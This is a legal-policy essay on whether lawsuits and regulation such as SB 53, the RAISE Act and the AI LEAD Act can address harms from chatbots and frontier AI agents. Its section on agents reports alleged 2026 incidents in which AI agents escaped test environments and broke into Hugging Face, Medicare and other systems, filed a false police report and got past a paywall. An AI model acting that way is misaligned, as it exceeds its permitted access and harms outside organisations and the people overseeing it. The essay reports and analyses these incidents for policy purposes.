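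OpenAI's response to the Raine suit is the strongest evidence that the lawsuits have achieved something. Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The next day, Fortune quoted OpenAI as saying its top priority was making sure ChatGPT doesn't "make a hard moment worse". About five weeks later, the company launched parental controls, which the parents had asked the court to order. OpenAI may have planned some of this already, but the suit must have made it more urgent.

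Two of the changes came before any lawsuit over the harm in question. OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable update about a week after releasing it, admitting that its answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon (2026)). It did so less than three weeks after Raine's death and months before anyone sued. Canadian officials got a promise from OpenAI within weeks of Tumbler Ridge, before the families sued.

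Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats with minors was the most drastic change, since the company lost some of its most devoted users, and it is also the hardest to explain. In announcing it, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. But a company is unlikely to say that a plaintiff was right while the lawsuit is still going on. Many of those news reports were also about the suits, and Garcia was one of the people pressing lawmakers to act. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September 2025 that chatbots build a psychiatric profile of children.

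The suits therefore probably made these changes happen sooner, partly by giving reporters and legislators a detailed story with a named victim. It is much less likely that the suits alone would have produced them. There is little public evidence on how many injuries the changes have prevented. Teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another company's chatbot. The changes protect adults less, although adults account for many of the injuries in the newer suits.

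### AI agents inside other people's systems

The chatbot cases have at least involved victims who could sue. The agent incidents of 2026 are closer to the dangers people fear from frontier AI, and a different set of plaintiffs has sued over them.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs are suing to freeze frontier AI development. They allege that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share models and data. The nonprofits also allege that an agent tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library, that another submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and that a third got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models.

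In June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

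State officials and nonprofits brought the best-known suits over these events. California's attorney general has centered his case on OpenAI's testing. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over the way OpenAI tests agents. None of these plaintiffs owns a system that the agents are said to have entered. It is uncertain whether Hugging Face, the Australian government or anyone else affected has brought its own claim or accepted a private payment.

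### Why a break-in may leave nobody to compensate

An organization that did sue might struggle to show a loss that tort law recognizes. The main California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over about two years. Intel asked him to stop, tried to block his emails, and then sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property such as computers. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi, four to three, because his emails had not damaged Intel's computers or stopped them from working properly. Intel had lost only its employees' time, including time spent trying to block the emails, and the court held that this was not an injury to the computers.

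Suppose an escaped agent enters Harlan Freight's network, looks around and leaves. Harlan pays investigators $80,000 to make sure nothing is missing. Under *Hamidi*, it might not recover any of this money, because its computers work as well as before. Harlan could try to argue that its case is different because the agent broke through a security barrier, which Hamidi did not do. It would have a stronger claim if the agent had altered files or slowed the network down.

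Negligence claims are unlikely to help, because of the rule against recovering purely financial loss. California's highest court applied that rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped from a storage well near Los Angeles for about four months, and thousands of residents temporarily moved away. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. The court rejected their claims because it saw no sensible way to decide how far from the leak the company's liability should extend.

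Congress has partly filled this gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of a computer break-in sue for the cost of responding to it, if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. Harlan's $80,000 would count. But the act applies to someone who gains access intentionally, and it expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software. If the developer was merely careless in letting the agent escape, the act would not help Harlan, which would still have trouble recovering this kind of loss under negligence law.

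This weakens one of the main hopes for using lawsuits against catastrophic risk. Weil's proposal depends on juries awarding large punitive damages after a small accident that could have been much worse, and the July break-in looks like such a case. But California does not allow punitive damages unless the tort actually harmed the plaintiff. If Harlan recovers nothing for its investigation, it gets no punitive damages either. Even if a court allowed the full $80,000, a punitive award nine times as large would be $720,000, and no frontier developer would redesign its tests to avoid that.

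The gas leak decision suggests that the same gap would appear in a very large accident. If a runaway AI agent shut down a port's computers for a month, the port could sue over its damaged systems. The trucking firms, shops and factories that depend on the port might lose far more, and most of them would have no claim in negligence. A developer's expected liability could then be a small part of the harm it risks causing, even if the developer has plenty of money.

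The states can seek penalties and court orders even if they lost nothing themselves. But many of their claims are about deceiving consumers, and Hugging Face was not deceived into buying anything. In those claims, the break-ins serve mainly as evidence that OpenAI's promises of safety were false. A company that lost only on those claims could comply by promising less. The Iowa and California claims that target the testing itself are better suited to preventing another escape.

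The eight states are relying on OpenAI's own admissions, whereas earlier lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents they had hidden for decades. Discovery may yet reveal more, such as why Australia heard nothing for about three months. Meanwhile, other developers can see that OpenAI gave its opponents much of the material for their complaints by publishing 19 incidents.

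## Can regulation supply what lawsuits lack?

OpenAI chose to publish its 19 incidents, and a rival that has seen the resulting lawsuits can choose to publish fewer. Courts can do little about this because they have no case until somebody knows enough to sue. A legislature can require every developer to report its incidents and let an agency examine a model that has not yet hurt anyone. In principle, regulation can fill most of the gaps in litigation, but regulators have to write rules for dangers they may not foresee and for companies that know more than they do. If they do this badly, regulation may be no better than slow litigation.

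### Main tool or backup?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should have a subsidiary role, filling the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI and supporting the regulator afterwards. One of their reasons is that liability works through a company's own estimate of the danger, and an overconfident company will estimate too low. If ten developers each estimate the risk of a similar release, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and it may simply have made the biggest mistake. A compulsory test would apply to that company whatever its estimate.

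They would keep lawsuits even if there were a good regulator. A lobbyist can concentrate on one federal agency but would find it harder to influence judges in fifty states. The prospect of paying victims also gives companies a reason to obey rules when inspectors can't easily check compliance.

Weil replied in August that liability should be the centerpiece. Developers take risks that other people bear, and he thinks the simplest answer is to make them pay for the harm, with punitive damages for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. Anyone who wants to limit AI risk has to estimate it, and his best argument is that juries can do this with more evidence than regulators. A regulator must decide how strict to be before a system is released, while a jury also has the evidence of how that system failed. Weil also thinks regulators are good at spreading known precautions but bad at making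 companies find new ones. He considers finding new ones vital because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

He is right that the jury will know more than a regulator, but it will learn this too late to affect the release it is judging. The developer has to decide whether to release the system at the same point a regulator would, and it may have preferred not to collect the information it needs to decide.

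The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weil wants legislatures to write the liability rules because judges would take too long, and the compulsory insurance he proposes is a kind of advance approval. He also accepts that some dangers need direct regulation. For example, if Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead of them, no court would make Meta pay for what OpenAI did.

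By 2026, Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, had moved further from Weil's position. He now calls strong regulation in advance "urgently required", partly because he thinks the most pressing task may be finding out what the dangers are.

### Rules for dangers nobody has named

Regulators are no better than anyone else at imagining new harms. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably cover harms that appear only when people use a system or other companies build on it. Retraining can also change a system after a regulator has examined it.

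SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, shows that legislators can anticipate models escaping control and still define the danger too narrowly. The statute requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. As enacted, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate category covers some models that deceive their own developers. The agents that allegedly broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than a year after the statute passed, are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

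Technical thresholds also go out of date. Ball points out that many proposed thresholds for size or computing power would have missed some of the most advanced systems because they ignored training done after the main run. He would regulate the whole company instead of individual models.

But a regulator can sometimes hold back a product without identifying the danger. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, found too little evidence that it was safe and kept asking for more. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, which doctors recognized only in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey could hold up the drug because the company had to show that it was safe. A plaintiff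 seeking a preliminary injunction under today's federal rule would have had to show that serious harm was likely, before anyone knew what the harm was.

Ramakrishnan's proposal would use the same advantage. The law would require developers to investigate their models' risks, and independent firms or officials would check that they had done so competently. The checkers would only need to recognize a poor investigation, which they could do without predicting the accident.

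Regulators would still have to decide when to approve a model. Drug regulators have established methods for judging whether a trial is good enough, but AI researchers have no accepted test for alignment. A cautious official could ask for more evidence indefinitely, and the public would lose any benefits the model might have brought. An official under pressure could approve it after tests that prove very little.

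### When the company knows more than the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An agency regulating AI would depend at least as much on the companies it regulates, since few outsiders can study an unreleased model.

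Such dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Ball notes that this can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than a company tend to defer to it. He worries just as much about lobbying by teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. They all have something to lose from AI, and a single AI agency would give them one place to ask for protection. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review every AI answer in their field.

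Congress may also create an agency and then fail to fund it. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It has old computer systems and too little money, even though both parties often support its work.

Judges do not know more about AI than regulators would, and they have less time to learn. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to let victims keep suing after an agency exists, but not to go without an agency.

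### Which system suits which harm?

Shavell compares liability and regulation by asking who understands the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. The answers differ for familiar, predicted and unimagined harms.

Liability works fairly well for familiar harms, such as Harlan Freight's deleted records. Regulation becomes more attractive once the right precaution is obvious. If hundreds of companies lose records in the same way, a rule requiring agents to ask before deleting anything permanently would be cheaper than hundreds of trials.

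Predicted AI catastrophes strengthen the case for regulation over lawsuits. If an AI model helps terrorists make a pathogen, the damages may exceed any company's assets, and investigators may never learn which model the terrorists used. The developer understands the model but may lack the government's secret information about weapons and the people trying to make them. Administrative cost is usually an argument for liability, but it matters less here because an agency would have to supervise only a handful of frontier developers.

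Left to itself, Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer bought the basic safety program when society needed the comprehensive one, at an extra cost to society of $1.61 billion. A regulator could require the comprehensive program, but it might overestimate the benefit. Suppose the program cut the risk of catastrophe to only 0.45 percent, rather than 0.1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under the advanced program. Requiring it instead of the advanced program would then prevent $100 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million, wasting $50 million. That is much less than $1.61 billion, although the comparison leaves out any benefits the public loses if the program delays a useful model.

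Nobody can understand a harm that no one has imagined, so Shavell's first condition favors neither lawsuits nor regulation. If the harm turns out to be small, lawsuits can compensate some victims and expose the danger, as they have with drugs already on the market. If it is enormous, the best hope is general precautions that don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. A regulator could require developers to release models in stages, report anything strange, and keep the ability to withdraw a model. Courts have no good way to impose such duties on every developer before an accident.

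Tran also wants governments to plan how to compensate victims. One model is the set of international funds that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. Such funds can also be cheap to run. Ball cites estimates that victims get about half the money in the tort system and 85 percent in the American vaccine program. But vaccines are an unusually clear public good. Tran warns that if taxpayers paid for AI injuries, companies would keep the profits while the public bore the losses. Developers could finance the fund instead, but that would make them more careful only if riskier companies paid more, which would require someone to measure the risk.

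### How a broken rule helps a plaintiff

Safety rules also make lawsuits easier to win. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights required by law was negligence in itself, unless the driver had an excuse. California's courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law, and some other states treat the violation as evidence for the jury to weigh. If a statute required agents to ask before permanently deleting anything, Harlan would hardly have to argue about breach, but it would still have to persuade the court that its records were property.

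The rule must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the English court rejected the claim because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. A developer that skipped a compulsory test for biological weapons would have the same defense if its agent deleted Harlan's files. If nobody had imagined a harm, there may be no relevant rule that the developer broke.

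This limits how much SB 53 can help victims. The largest developers must follow their own published safety plans, but only the attorney general can seek the statute's penalties. A victim could still sue for negligence and argue that the developer's failure to follow its plan proves carelessness. But the plans concern catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would argue that the legislature did not have in mind harm involving one freight company's records.

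### How much protection should compliance give?

A company that obeys every regulation can usually still lose a negligence case. Compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may decide that the standards were too low. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, although Ford argued that the car met federal standards.

Legislatures can make compliance with regulation a full defense. From 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024, Michigan protected drug companies from most injury suits over drugs that federal regulators had approved, unless the company had deceived the regulators. The protection applied even when a danger emerged after approval, which is a serious drawback for a technology whose dangers are still largely unknown.

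Ball's shield for developers who accept private oversight is narrower, because it covers only customers' misuse. He thinks general-purpose AI should be treated like a phone company, which nobody can sue because a criminal used its lines for fraud. The shield would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or models that escape during internal use. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, certify developers and audit them every year. If the commission found one of these bodies negligent, it could cancel that body's license, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection.

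That last threat is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, but it may be too drastic to use. If one body had certified three of the five largest developers, the commission would hesitate to expose all three because of one company's failure. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one client could also ruin a certifier, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

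SB 813, a California proposal by Senator Jerry McNerney, involved a similar exchange. In an early version, certification by an approved private body would have given developers a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields can keep safety practices from improving, because companies gain less by exceeding the standard. In the earlier example, $2 million of extra testing prevented $2.5 million of expected harm. A certified developer immune from every resulting suit would save nothing on damages by doing that testing. A weaker protection, which Ball considers acceptable, would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This seems the better choice while standards are new, because a victim could still show that the certifier had missed something.

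### Required reports as evidence

Mandatory reporting stops developers from hiding incidents they know about, but they may still prefer not to look for problems. SB 53 exempts incident reports from ordinary public-records requests, but a plaintiff may still be able to get the company's own copy through discovery.

Aviation law offers a compromise. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, so its investigators can discuss causes without deciding who pays. Plaintiffs can still use much of the factual evidence investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could protect an official investigator's conclusions while leaving the logs available to victims. Legislatures could go further, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, and count investigating and documenting a risk as evidence of care.

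### What American law requires so far

| Measure | Main provisions | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans; most critical incidents reported within 15 days | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans; incidents reported within 72 hours | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
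| California's SB 813 | Private certification in exchange for protection in court | Private certifiers under state oversight | Proposal |
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems treated as products; federal right to sue developers | Victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board review | No one | Voluntary; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |

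Neither state statute lets an official block a dangerous release. The RAISE Act would originally have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Both statutes therefore provide mainly information, which courts need, and do very little to make up for courts' lack of power to prevent harm.

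The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would change the rules for these lawsuits. It would settle whether AI is a product, which could otherwise take years to litigate in Harlan's case, and limit developers' use of contracts to escape liability. But it would still rely mostly on lawsuits by people who have already been harmed.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes an order signed in June that lets federal officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Early access helps officials look for dangers that have been predicted, but a month gives them little time to search for dangers no one has thought of.

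### Could Congress override the states?

Federal law can override state law, a principle called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

Several members of Congress have since tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose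 a duty of care on AI companies, and give the federal government power to stop unsafe releases. Neither state statute includes a power to stop releases.

Congress has been slow too. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, three House members released the outline of another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

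Whether preemption would also stop lawsuits could depend on the statute's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute prevented states from enforcing their own boat-safety "law or regulation". The Supreme Court let a man sue over the unguarded propeller that had killed his wife, partly because those words did not naturally cover judge-made tort law. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones, and the Court blocked an injured patient's suit because it counted tort duties as requirements.

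Harlan's suit would probably survive under the House draft's wording, since negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI. The draft would be much more likely to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress overrode them without replacing their reporting duties, plaintiffs could still sue but would have less evidence.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

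The accord had no dates until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the controls are supposed "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The break-in that allegedly happened in July would be access of this kind. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

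Tort law could give these promises some force, because courts compare a company's conduct with industry practice. If outside audits become normal among leading developers, a developer that causes an accident without having hired an auditor will have trouble justifying that choice. An ignored warning from an auditor would be even better evidence against a company, if the plaintiff could obtain it.

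The accord's main weakness may be who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The six AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let a federal agency assign the auditors, though Ramakrishnan's warning that few experts are independent of the industry would still apply.
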